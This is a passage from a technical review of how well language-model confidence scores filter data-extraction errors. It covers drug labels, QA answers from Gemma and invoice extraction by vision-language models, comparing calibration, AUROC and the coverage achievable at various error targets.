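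An entity from Drug Interactions had to score at least 0.99997 to pass, and one from Contraindications at least 0.9995. Among the test entities that passed, 94.8% were correct in Drug Interactions and 96.6% in Contraindications, so the Drug Interactions filter narrowly missed its target and hardly improved accuracy. Together, the two filters would send about 5,200 entities to review, of which about 300 (5.8%) would be wrong, compared with 5.3% of entities picked at random.

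ECE does not detect this because it is always low when errors are rare and scores are high. A constant score of 1 would give an ECE and a Brier score equal to the error rate, and the published values are close to the error rate in most sections.

The rejection rates also depend on which of GPT-5-mini's grades count as correct. If a grade of 2, "mostly supported", had counted, Drug Interactions would have met the 5% target with nothing rejected. The section's average grade was 2.92 out of 3, so entities lost an average of 8 points per 100. More than five in every 100 must have lost at least one point, because the section missed the target without a filter. That leaves at most three points for larger losses, so no more than about 3% of the entities can have received a grade of 0 or 1. Whether accepting a grade of 2 would be reasonable depends on what errors it covers and how the data is used,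 since a missing qualifier may not matter in a search index but could in a prescribing system.

### The 1% target

For the whole set of labels, any error-rate target above 2.3% can be met without filtering. At a 1% target, a perfect ranker could accept 98.7% of the entities and send about 1,500 to review. GPT-4.1's scores had no usable threshold, so the procedure rejected all 110,664 entities.

As with the radiology reports at 5%, either the software applied an extra condition or many entities tied for the highest score. If they tied, more than 1% of those entities were wrong, and no threshold could separate the wrong ones from the correct ones.

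The name of the label section would have been more useful than the confidence score for deciding what to accept. Pregnancy and Geriatric Use together had about two errors in 1,013 entities, so accepting both sections in full would have met the 1% target. This rule would have covered less than 1% of the data, but a single threshold on the confidence score covered none. Proving that such a rule is safe is harder, because certifying a 1% error rate at 95% confidence takes 299 entities without an error, and the calibration half of Geriatric Use held only about 234.

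### Pediatric Use and the pooled threshold

With a 5% error target, a single threshold for all sections accepts every entity, including the 1,954 from Pediatric Use, more than a quarter of which are wrong. That section accounts for under 2% of the entities but about 20% of the errors. The average error rate stays low because Adverse Reactions and Indications & Usage make up 89% of the data.

The pooled error rate is a fair guide for someone searching the database for side effects, but it is badly misleading for someone looking up whether a child can take a drug. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a related problem in which filtering by confidence raises average accuracy but widens the gaps between groups. Starting with a model that was equally accurate on every group remedied the problem there. In the drug labels, the pooled threshold filters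 nothing, so it leaves the existing gap in place.

When Shrestha and Kim set a threshold for Pediatric Use alone, they had to reject the whole section. A high base error rate explains most of this. A perfect ranker would have to reject 22%, and a score with an AUROC of 0.70 would reject about 97% under the normal model. A more lenient grading rule would not have helped enough, because the average grade of 2.52 means that at least 11% of the entities received a 0 or a 1.

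Separate thresholds therefore work well for Pediatric Use and badly for the two sections near 5%, Drug Interactions and Contraindications. Sending all of Pediatric Use to review and accepting everything else would lower the overall error rate from 2.3% to 1.9%. Also applying the thresholds for the other two sections would lower it only to 1.7% and would add about 5,200 reviews. A reviewer would find an error in about one in four entities from Pediatric Use, compared with one in 17 of those rejected from the other two sections.

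Many of the 502 errors in Pediatric Use may be repeats. Generic drugs in the US must largely repeat the label of the original, so if the 1,000 labels include many versions of the same drugs, GPT-4.1 may have made the same error on the same sentence many times. In that case, correcting the prompt might fix many of the section's errors, and the section's error rate could be quite different for other drugs.

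### Was GPT-4.1 underconfident?

Shrestha and Kim's central finding is that GPT-4.1 is underconfident on most sections of the drug labels but overconfident on radiology reports. To explain the underconfidence, they argue that the labels' standard structure makes extraction easy, while the model assigns "conservative probabilities", perhaps because similar text in its training data rewarded careful hedging.

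The published figures contradict the second part of this explanation. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average score and accuracy, so the average score was at least 0.977 − 0.018 = 0.959 on the drug labels and at most 0.945 on the radiology reports. GPT-4.1 was therefore more confident on the drug labels. If it looks underconfident there, the reason is that its accuracy was 18 points higher than on the radiology reports.

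It was not underconfident across the whole range of scores either. The entities accepted from Drug Interactions all scored at least 0.99997, which implies at most about three errors in 100,000, but more than 5% of them were wrong. Shrestha and Kim base their claim on calibration curves whose points mostly lie above the diagonal. Each bin is one point on the curve, so a bin with a few dozen entities looks as important as one with tens of thousands. Entities with middling scores may well have been right more often than their scores implied, but those with scores near 1, where most of the scores lie, were right less often.

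Some scores were certainly too low, because every test entity from Geriatric Use was correct and any score below 1 for those entities was underconfident. The size-weighted average of the sections' ECEs is 0.021, higher than the 0.018 reported for the pooled data. This suggests that some scores were too low and others too high, and that the gaps partly cancelled out in the pooled data.

### How labelling affects the contrast

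The two experiments also defined a correct extraction differently. A radiology entity had to match a radiologist's annotation exactly in wording and type, whereas a drug-label entity only had to be judged by GPT-5-mini as supported by the text. Exact matching counts more extractions as errors, which makes the same confidence scores look more overconfident.

In *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model*, FDA researchers Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to extract side effects from 476 drug label sections and scored the same output in two ways. Precision was 85.8% when terms had to match the human annotations exactly and 90.6% when a language model also accepted terms with a similar meaning. A model with an average confidence of 88% would be overconfident by the first measure and underconfident by the second. The looser measure is not necessarily more accurate.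 For example, it matched "infusion-related reaction" with "injection site reaction", although the first usually affects the whole body and the second only the skin around the needle.

A gain of 4.8 points would close about a third of GPT-4.1's 14.7-point gap on the radiology reports. Larger gains are possible. In *Beyond Exact Match* (2024), a study of models that extract events from text, replacing exact matching with a language-model judge raised precision by more than 20% on average, and by more for models that generate text than for those that classify it. A gain of that size on the radiology reports would reverse the direction of the miscalibration.

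There is also evidence that labelling isn't the whole explanation, because a language-model judge doesn't automatically make a model look underconfident. GPT-5-mini graded Pediatric Use by the same rules as the other sections, and GPT-4.1 was clearly overconfident there. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of records from 10,000 clinical visits, also used a language model as the judge and found overconfidence.

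### Errors by the judge

Shrestha and Kim say that GPT-5-mini may have introduced systematic biases. They modelled the grading on VeriFact, a system that checks statements about patients against their medical records. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found agreement of up to 92.7% between VeriFact's verdicts and a consensus of clinicians on summaries written by a language model. But VeriFact used a different model, Llama 3.1 70B, and three verdicts instead of four grades, so this result doesn't validate GPT-5-mini. Checking an entity against one drug label is easier than searching a patient's whole record, but a judge would still have to be much more reliable than VeriFact to measure an error rate of 2.3% accurately.

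Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the same judge can overestimate low accuracies and underestimate high ones, because it has many wrong answers to pass when accuracy is low and many correct ones to fail when accuracy is high. If GPT-5-mini passed 30% of wrong entities and failed 1% of correct ones, the true error rate under their correction formula would be about 36% in Pediatric Use instead of 25.7%, and 0.4% in Adverse Reactions instead of 1.3%.

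A judge would have to be very lenient to make the scores look underconfident when they are not. If the average score was 0.959, the lowest value consistent with the published ECE, GPT-5-mini would have to miss about 44% of all errors before true accuracy fell to that level. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) shows how a judge can become too lenient. In tests on questions about videos, filling the judge's prompt mostly with examples of accepted answers raised measured accuracy by as much as 26.8 points. Using mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect.

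Wrong labels also make a confidence score look worse at ranking. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random labelling mistakes, in which flipping 1% of labels would lower an AUROC of 0.85 only to 0.84. However, the formula holds only when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. In general,

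$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12=(1-\kappa_+-\kappa_-)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

where κ₊ is the share of mislabelled items among those labelled correct and κ₋ is the share among those labelled incorrect. If GPT-5-mini failed just 1% of the correct drug-label entities at random and made no other mistakes, about 43% of the apparent errors would be correct extractions. An AUROC of 0.85 would then appear as 0.70.

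Random labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the result for Drug Interactions, though. About nine in ten of the apparent errors would have to be correct extractions for such mistakes to reduce an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.52. Checking about a hundred of the apparent errors by hand would test this. Using GPT-5-mini to grade the radiology extractions too would show how much of the contrast with the radiology reports comes from labelling.

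## Eight confidence scores for one model's answers

In the radiology and drug-label experiments, accuracy and ranking varied together, which made it hard to tell how much each contributed to the rejection rate. Alves and Vermeersch mostly avoid this problem by comparing eight confidence scores on the answers of one small open model, gemma-2-2b-it. The model's own stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but it accepted no answers at a 5% error target. A classifier that used the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 but accepted 62.1% of the answers at the same target.

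### The answers and the scores

Of the 10,705 answers, 98.5% come from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The model had to copy the shortest phrase in the passage that answered the question, much like extracting one field from a document. The other 164 answers come from TruthfulQA, used here as a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are common misconceptions. A SQuAD answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer without being much longer, or if its words overlapped closely enough with those of a reference answer. Overall, 81% of the answers counted as correct.

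Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden-state classifier takes the 2,304 numbers from Gemma's last layer at the final token of its output, multiplies each by a fitted weight, and converts the sum into a probability. Alves and Vermeersch fitted the weights on about 75,000 other answers, which they had graded automatically.

Many commercial models do not expose their hidden states, so three other classifiers use only text. A separate encoder turns the passage, question and answer into lists of numbers, which logistic regression, a random forest or XGBoost then uses to predict whether the answer is correct. The last two each combine many decision trees.

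The token log-probability score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer field. Its AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.64 when the mean covers Gemma's whole output.

The remaining scores come from asking a model. For the self-score, Gemma fills in an extra output field with the probability that its answer is correct. For the judge score, a separate call gives Gemma the passage, the question and the answer, and Gemma writes a short reason followed by a probability. Laya is a typed-decision model, which takes a text and a question and returns a probability without writing any text. For the Laya score, the question is whether Gemma's answer is correct.

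The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Adding a field for the self-score changes what Gemma writes, so that score comes from a separate run, in which 80% of the answers were correct. The difference between runs is too small to explain the results. Training is a more important difference, because the four classifiers were trained on answers to the same kinds of questions and the other four scores involved no such training. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and they have not published their code.

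### Calibration and coverage

The last three columns of the table give the share of answers that could be accepted using each score while keeping 90%, 95% or 97% of the accepted answers correct (target error rates of 10%, 5% and 3%).

| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
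| Text classifier, XGBoost | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Text classifier, random forest | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text classifier, logistic regression | 0.23 | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Typed-decision model (Laya) | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
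| Judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three scores with the lowest ECE accept almost nothing at the 95% accuracy target. The random forest has the highest ECE but the second-best coverage.

At that target, the hidden-state classifier would accept about 6,650 answers, of which about 330 would be wrong. A reviewer would check the other 4,060 and find 43% of them wrong. With the random forest, the review queue would be twice as long, and only 24% of the answers in it would be wrong. A perfect ranker could accept 85% of the answers, considerably more than even the best score allows.

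Murphy's decomposition shows how the self-score can have a low ECE and still be a poor filter. Gemma gave almost every answer the same score, and that score was fairly close to its overall accuracy. The reliability term is therefore low, at 0.006, but resolution is also low, at 0.012 out of a possible 0.16. The hidden-state classifier's resolution is five times as high, but its reliability term of 0.07 cancels the benefit. Its Brier score is 0.16, the same as for a constant score equal to the overall accuracy.

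Laya and the token log-probability tied for the lowest Brier score, 0.13, but at the 95% target the token log-probability accepts 15.4% of the answers and Laya accepts 0.2%. Resolution is a better guide than ECE or the Brier score, but it can also be misleading. Laya and the judge have the same resolution, yet at the 90% target Laya accepts 57.3% of the answers and the judge accepts 0.5%.

### Why the best score was poorly calibrated

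The hidden-state classifier is underconfident, largely because of how Alves and Vermeersch weighted its training data. Three quarters of the training answers were correct, so they balanced the two classes by giving each correct answer a third of the weight of a wrong one. This lowers the classifier's estimated odds that an answer is correct to about a third of the true odds. For example, an answer with a 90% chance of being correct has odds of 9 to 1, but the classifier would estimate odds of 3 to 1 and give it a score of 0.75.

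Grading widened the gap because each training question had one reference answer, while the test questions had 1.7 on average, so more test answers counted as correct. With a single reference per question, test accuracy would have been 74%, and the reliability term would have fallen to 0.03.

As a result, the threshold that gives 95% accuracy is only 0.53. A company that took the scores literally and set the threshold at 0.95 would send far more answers to review than it needed to.

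Platt scaling removed almost all of the miscalibration. It cut the classifier's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the lowest of the eight. The classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.88 because an increasing mapping preserves the ranking. The self-score's ECE also fell, from 0.07 to 0.009, but the self-score remained just as poor a filter. After scaling, all eight scores were almost equally well calibrated, with ECEs of at most 0.02, although their coverage differed greatly.

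### Similar AUROCs, different coverage

The token log-probability and the three text classifiers all have an AUROC of 0.80. At the 90% accuracy target, their coverage is also similar, between 71.8% and 75.2%. At the 95% target, coverage ranges from 9.0% to 22.7%.

The next table helps show what goes wrong by comparing the coverage that Alves and Vermeersch measured with the coverage that the earlier model of normally distributed scores predicts from AUROC and the 81% base accuracy.

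| Score | AUROC | Predicted at 90% | Measured at 90% | Predicted at 95% | Measured at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.88 | 84% | 85.5% | 65% | 62.1% |
| Token log-probability and text classifiers | 0.80 | 73% | 72–75% | 41% | 9–23% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 60% | 57.3% | 21% | 0.2% |

At the 90% target, the predictions are within three percentage points of the measured values, so AUROC would have been a good basis for choosing a score. At 95%, the prediction is still close for the hidden-state classifier but far too high for the others. Correct answers must pass the threshold at about 4.5 times the rate of wrong ones to meet this target, but too many wrong answers have scores near the top. Laya reaches 95% accuracy only on its 20 or so highest-scored answers.

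Laya's confidence was also poor at separating its right decisions from its wrong ones in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026). In one test, the models had to decide which of Facebook's hate-speech policies a message broke, if any. Laya was right 22.0% of the time, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.570. Jev, a commercial typed-decision model, was right 51.0% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.749.

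Laya's Brier score in this test was 0.214, compared with 0.223 for Jev, and Mazzoni and Failla therefore call it competitive. But the Brier score's uncertainty term is lower for a model that is usually wrong than for one that is right half the time. Laya's confidence scores did worse than a constant confidence of 0.22, which would have given it a Brier score of 0.172. Jev's did better than a constant, which would have scored 0.250. When Laya's confidence was 0.8 or higher, it was right only 27.9% of the time.

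### Scores with few distinct values

The judge has an AUROC of 0.72, for which the normal model predicts 54% coverage at the 90% target, but its measured coverage is 0.5%. The judge used only 13 distinct scores for the 10,705 answers, and the self-score took only eight values. In both cases, nearly all the answers share one value, so any threshold must accept or reject them together.

The judge could still be useful with a more lenient error target. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 94% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. That is about 87% of all answers, and 13% of those accepted are wrong. A company with a 15% error target would have to review only about one answer in eight, but with a 10% target it would have to review almost everything.

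On the six other datasets that Alves and Vermeersch tested, a low self-score was a good reason to reject an answer, even though a high one did not justify accepting it. Roughly 7% of the answers had a self-score below 0.5. Nearly all of these were wrong, and they made up about 18% of all the errors.

Larger models also tend to repeat a few scores. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight different values, and more than half of its replies were 95. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly, and turning on reasoning did not solve the problem for either model.

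With so few scores, a small gain in accuracy can require a large increase in rejection. Rejecting 23.6% of Qwen's labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a 98% target meant reviewing an extra 16% of the data.

This example makes the problem look worse than it is. The test had 872 sentences, as Merdjanovska and colleagues report, so the lower threshold accepted about 667 labels, 14 of them wrong. It would have met the target with one fewer error. A company could also accept everything above the stricter threshold plus a random selection from the group just below it. That group has about 140 labels, about 5% of them wrong. Accepting 118 of them would keep the expected error rate at 2% and reject only 26% of the data. Random selection cannot help when even the labels with the highest score miss the target, as with Gemma's self-score.

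Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using the probabilities of the digits instead of only the number that the model writes:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95 after giving the tens digit a 0.8 probability of being 9 and a 0.2 probability of being 8. If the 5 is certain, the score becomes (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 80) + 5 = 93. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 distinct scores and reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. It improved the overall ranking only slightly, raising average AUROC over four datasets from 0.661 to 0.670.

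Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, got a larger gain from a similar method, which they applied to Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answers to mathematics problems. AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765, but ECE fell only from 0.472 to 0.442, which is still very high. They also trained the model to express its confidence through the relative probability of two reserved tokens. This gave 372 usable thresholds on mathematics problems and 932 on programming problems, compared with 10 to 34 for the stated numbers.

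Tied confidence scores can also distort evaluation. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five scores by the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, where higher is better. Self-consistency with four samples ranked first, at 0.808, when they joined the points on the curve with straight lines, but last, at 0.683, when they used steps.

To see why, suppose all four samples agree on every question and 70% of the answers are correct. Every answer then gets the same score. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the system rejects every answer, so a straight line from 70% to 100% gives an area of 0.85. The steps give 0.70, which is the accuracy the system would have at any coverage.

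### Thresholds on new answers

The coverage figures in the first table could be too high because Alves and Vermeersch chose each threshold on the same answers they used to measure coverage. To check this, they divided the answers into ten parts, chose a threshold on nine and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for each part. The hidden-state classifier's coverage at the 95% target fell only from 62.1% to 61.9%, and its accepted answers met all three accuracy targets.

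The logistic-regression text classifier did worse. With thresholds chosen for 97% accuracy, only 94.2% of its accepted answers were correct, so the error rate was nearly twice the target. These thresholds accepted only 2.8% of answers, which would be about 300 in the full sample, and at a 3% error rate nine of those can be wrong. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, nine errors in 300 answers would put the 95% upper bound on the true error rate at about 5.2%.

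The hidden-state classifier accepts far more answers, 6,650 in total. With that many, a threshold fixed in advance would pass a 95% confidence test for a 5% error target if at most about 4.5% of them were wrong. Alves and Vermeersch do not leave this margin below the target, and they claim no guarantee.

### Results on six other datasets

Without retraining any of the classifiers, Alves and Vermeersch applied the eight scores to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, which all supply a passage with each question. Gemma answered only 65% of these correctly. The hidden-state classifier still had the highest AUROC on every dataset, but its overall AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

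Choosing a new threshold on the new answers restored 95% accuracy, but coverage was 20.7%, about a third of the original figure. Coverage was at most 0.4% with any of the other scores.

Alves and Vermeersch say they cannot separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of changes in the scores with their data. The normal model allows a rough estimate, since it fits this classifier well in both settings. It predicts 65% coverage on the original answers and 20% on the new ones. Predicted coverage would have been 35% if only Gemma's accuracy had fallen and 51% if only AUROC had fallen. Whichever change is applied first, lower accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the predicted drop.

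The results also varied between datasets. RelationExtraction, which asks for single facts stated in short texts, is the closest to data extraction. Gemma answered 82% of these questions correctly, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.90. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier accepted 94% of the correct answers, and 94% of the answers it accepted were correct. On TextbookQA, which uses passages from school textbooks, the classifier accepted only 21% of the correct answers at the same threshold. RelationExtraction supplies about a quarter of the questions, so it probably accounts for much of the 20.7% coverage.

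### Would other models give the same result?

Gemma has only about two billion parameters, and larger models can be better at judging their own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the model answered from memory. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825, far above Gemma's 0.57, but its ECE was also higher than Gemma's, at 0.178.

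A linear classifier on the hidden states still did better, beating stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score in every comparison across two models and four sets of questions. On real Google searches, for example, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.826, compared with 0.705 for stated confidence. Xi and colleagues found that the classifier mainly identifies which questions a model can answer. It was much weaker at picking the correct answer from several attempts at the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650. This weakness matters little for a filter that receives one answer per question, but it limits the classifier's use for choosing between competing values.

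Size also affects how well a model can check its answers in a second call. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7B Qwen model checked its own answers to the science questions in ARC-Challenge. At a 10% error target, coverage was 46.3% with this check, compared with 0.9% with average token log-probabilities. A 1.5B model reached only 9.6% when it checked its own answers. The judge's 0.5% coverage in the Gemma experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a larger judge could do.

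*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why stated confidence misses information in the hidden states. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction in the hidden states that predicts stated confidence was at right angles to the direction that predicts accuracy. A model's stated confidence may therefore depend on something other than its internal evidence about whether it is right.

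The hidden-state classifier might also improve if it used a different layer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer of Gemma-2-2B for recognizing correct answers to TruthfulQA was the 16th of 26, with an AUROC of 0.93. Alves and Vermeersch used the last layer and got an AUROC of 0.62 on their 164 TruthfulQA answers, which were too few to rank the eight scores. The two AUROCs are not directly comparable because Cho and colleagues used correct and incorrect answers supplied by the dataset instead of answers the model had chosen.

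Cho and colleagues also found much worse transfer between datasets. Classifiers trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on others, while training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 for most models. The six extra datasets in the Gemma experiment all used the same prompt and grading rules as SQuAD, which may explain why its classifier transferred so well.

A company may not need 75,000 labelled answers to train such a classifier. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.907 on TruthfulQA with 400 labelled examples, using a simple rule that compares each hidden state with the averages for correct and incorrect answers. The company does need access to the hidden states, which most models sold through an API don't provide. In the Gemma experiment, the best text-only score accepted 75.2% of the answers at a 10% error target, but no more than 22.7% at 5%.

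## Two vision-language models on invoices and order forms

A vision-language model can extract values directly from an image of a page. In September 2026, Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tested two such models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On advertising order forms, 63.3% of Qwen's extractions and 63.7% of Gemini's were correct. But when the system used each model's stated confidence as the score, with a 20% error target, it accepted 10.4% of Qwen's extractions and only 0.2% of Gemini's. With a classifier that also examined the page, it accepted nearly 80% of either model's extractions at the same target.

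### Documents and matching rules

The order forms come from *VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which includes 641 invoices and receipts for political advertising on American television. The synthetic invoices come from *FATURA* (Limam, Dhiaf and Kessentini, 2023), and the real business documents come from DocILE, introduced in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues, 2023). Like VRDU's invoices and receipts, 53.7% of DocILE's hand-labelled documents come from broadcasters' files on political advertising.

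Jin and colleagues tested the models on 500 documents from DocILE (19 field types), 200 from FATURA (14 field types) and 200 from VRDU (9 field types). They prompted the models to give the exact text of each field with a confidence from 0 to 100, and to omit absent fields.

Names, addresses and identifiers had to match the reference exactly, ignoring differences in accents, capitalization, spaces and punctuation. Qwen's "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" counted as wrong because the reference had only "Cumulus-Lake Charles". Amounts had to be within half a cent of the reference.

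The rule for dates requires two shared components, but it is even more lenient than that suggests. It counts a two-digit number both as itself and as a year, so 06 stands for 6 and for 2006. Read literally, the rule treats 06/15/2020 and 06/28/2019 as the same date because they share both numbers. In VRDU, the first and last days of a campaign replace the issue date and due date. A model that swapped them would be marked correct on both if the campaign began and ended in the same month.

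Most errors were text that appears on the page but does not match the reference for that field, rather than misreadings. Jin and colleagues searched for each extracted value in the page's text, as read by separate character-recognition software. In VRDU, they found about 98% of both models' values, so at least 94% of the errors must be of this kind. In DocILE, the share was at least 70% for both models. When a model perfectly copies the wrong company name, the clarity of the text would not lower its confidence.

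### Stated confidence at equal accuracy

The table shows the results for stated confidence. The last column gives the coverage that the normal model of scores predicts from accuracy and AUROC.

| Collection | Model | Extractions | Correct | AUROC | Accepted at 10% target | Accepted at 20% target | Predicted at 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | Qwen | 5,141 | 51.7% | 0.736 | 1.6% | 12.2% | 20% |
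| DocILE | Gemini | 5,077 | 53.8% | 0.702 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 15% |
| FATURA | Qwen | 1,850 | 60.2% | 0.614 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| FATURA | Gemini | 1,767 | 63.9% | 0.597 | 7.0% | 18.1% | 3% |
| VRDU | Qwen | 1,698 | 63.3% | 0.597 | 2.9% | 10.4% | 2% |
| VRDU | Gemini | 1,666 | 63.7% | 0.550 | 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

On VRDU, Qwen also has the higher AUROC, so we would expect it to have an advantage, but only of about two points. FATURA is a clearer test of what AUROC doesn't measure, because the two models' AUROCs are almost equal. After accounting for Gemini's slightly higher accuracy, the normal model predicts about 3% coverage for both, but the system could accept 18.1% of Gemini's extractions and 0.4% of Qwen's.

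Gemini and Qwen differ in their most confident extractions. If exactly 20% of the Gemini extractions accepted from FATURA were wrong, the accepted group contained about 23% of its correct extractions and 10% of its wrong ones. This group accounts for most of Gemini's discrimination, since AUROC among the other 82% of its extractions would be only about 0.54. Qwen's confidence separates correct from wrong extractions about as well overall, but the separation must occur lower in the ranking, where a strict filter cannot use it.

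A single recurring mistake could place many errors among the highest-confidence extractions. Suppose a model always takes the wrong date for one of nine equally common fields, with full confidence. Those errors make up 11% of all extractions and pass every threshold. To keep errors to 20% of accepted extractions, the system would have to accept at least 55% of all extractions, with no other errors among them. A separate threshold for that field would solve the problem. Jin and colleagues do not break down the results for stated confidence by field, so it is unclear whether this happened.

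Gemini's confidence scores were more useful than the other model's on FATURA but less useful on VRDU and DocILE, so a company could not choose between the two models using results from someone else's documents.

### Ties and the caution of the gate

Tied scores made Gemma's self-score and judge score poor filters, and they may explain some of the very low coverages. Jin and colleagues call stated confidence "often saturated" but do not report the number of distinct scores.

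Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted the distinct scores used in 25 combinations of model and yes-or-no task. The median was six, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older relative of the model that OCBC tested, used four to six. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six combinations where they tried it.

Saturated scores can still have an AUROC well above 0.5. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave the highest rating to 87–97% of their answers, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. All of that discrimination came from the 3–13% of answers they rated lower. Qwen's result on FATURA would fit this pattern.

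The OCBC scores should have fewer ties than these, because Jin and colleagues averaged the stated confidence over five runs. Their baseline was therefore not the single call they describe when comparing it with self-consistency.

Another possible cause is the gate, OCBC's name for the Learn Then Test step that sets the threshold. At 95% confidence, a 20% error target requires at least 14 accepted extractions, all correct, so a search that starts with fewer than 14 will stop before accepting anything.

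A few confident errors can also end a search that stops at the first failure before it reaches a lower threshold that would pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by starting the search at several points and dividing the allowed failure probability among them. This might have helped Gemini on DocILE, where the normal model predicts 15% coverage but the gate accepted 0.6%.

The smallest coverages are hard to reconcile with any valid gate. On VRDU, 0.2% of Gemini's extractions is about three values, far too few to certify anything. The reported coverages for self-consistency, between 0% and 1.4%, also look too low. With five runs, even the strictest threshold accepts every value on which all runs agree, which should be a large group. The software may have ordered tied values arbitrarily and accepted only the first few. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this problem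 by using the expected error rate under a random order within each tied group.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Self-consistency had an AUROC between 0.544 and 0.728, and its coverage never exceeded 0.4% at a 10% target. Jin and colleagues conclude that it is no stronger than stated confidence. That holds for DocILE and FATURA, but on VRDU self-consistency was slightly better for both models (AUROC 0.629 against 0.597 for Qwen).

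They say it is weak because repeated sampling detects only errors that vary between runs. If a model mistakes the footer date for the issue date every time, all five runs agree and the error gets the highest possible score.

The acceptance condition limits how many such errors a filter can tolerate. For Qwen on VRDU, a 10% target requires correct extractions to pass at 5.2 times the rate of wrong ones. Even if every correct value appeared in all five runs, at most 19% of the wrong values could. On DocILE, where Qwen made more errors, the limit is 12%. More runs would not filter out an error that the model makes every time.

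Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They sampled each question 15 times and called an error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. A detector based on disagreement between samples had AUROCs of 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

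Reasoning before answering may make this worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves everything else about the model unchanged. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong samples for a question and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. With reasoning on, this probability rose in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 on one multiple-choice test. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so it might still reduce the review queue. OCBC ran both of its models with reasoning off, and Althoubi's questions came from mathematics and multiple-choice tests, so the effect of reasoning on extraction is unknown.

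Self-consistency does better when errors vary. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device language model whose stated confidence averaged about 99%. Agreement among five samples separated right from wrong answers better than any of the scores that need less computation. It beat the best of those scores by 0.108 in AUROC on arithmetic problems, and it beat a confidence-based score by 0.194 on factual questions.

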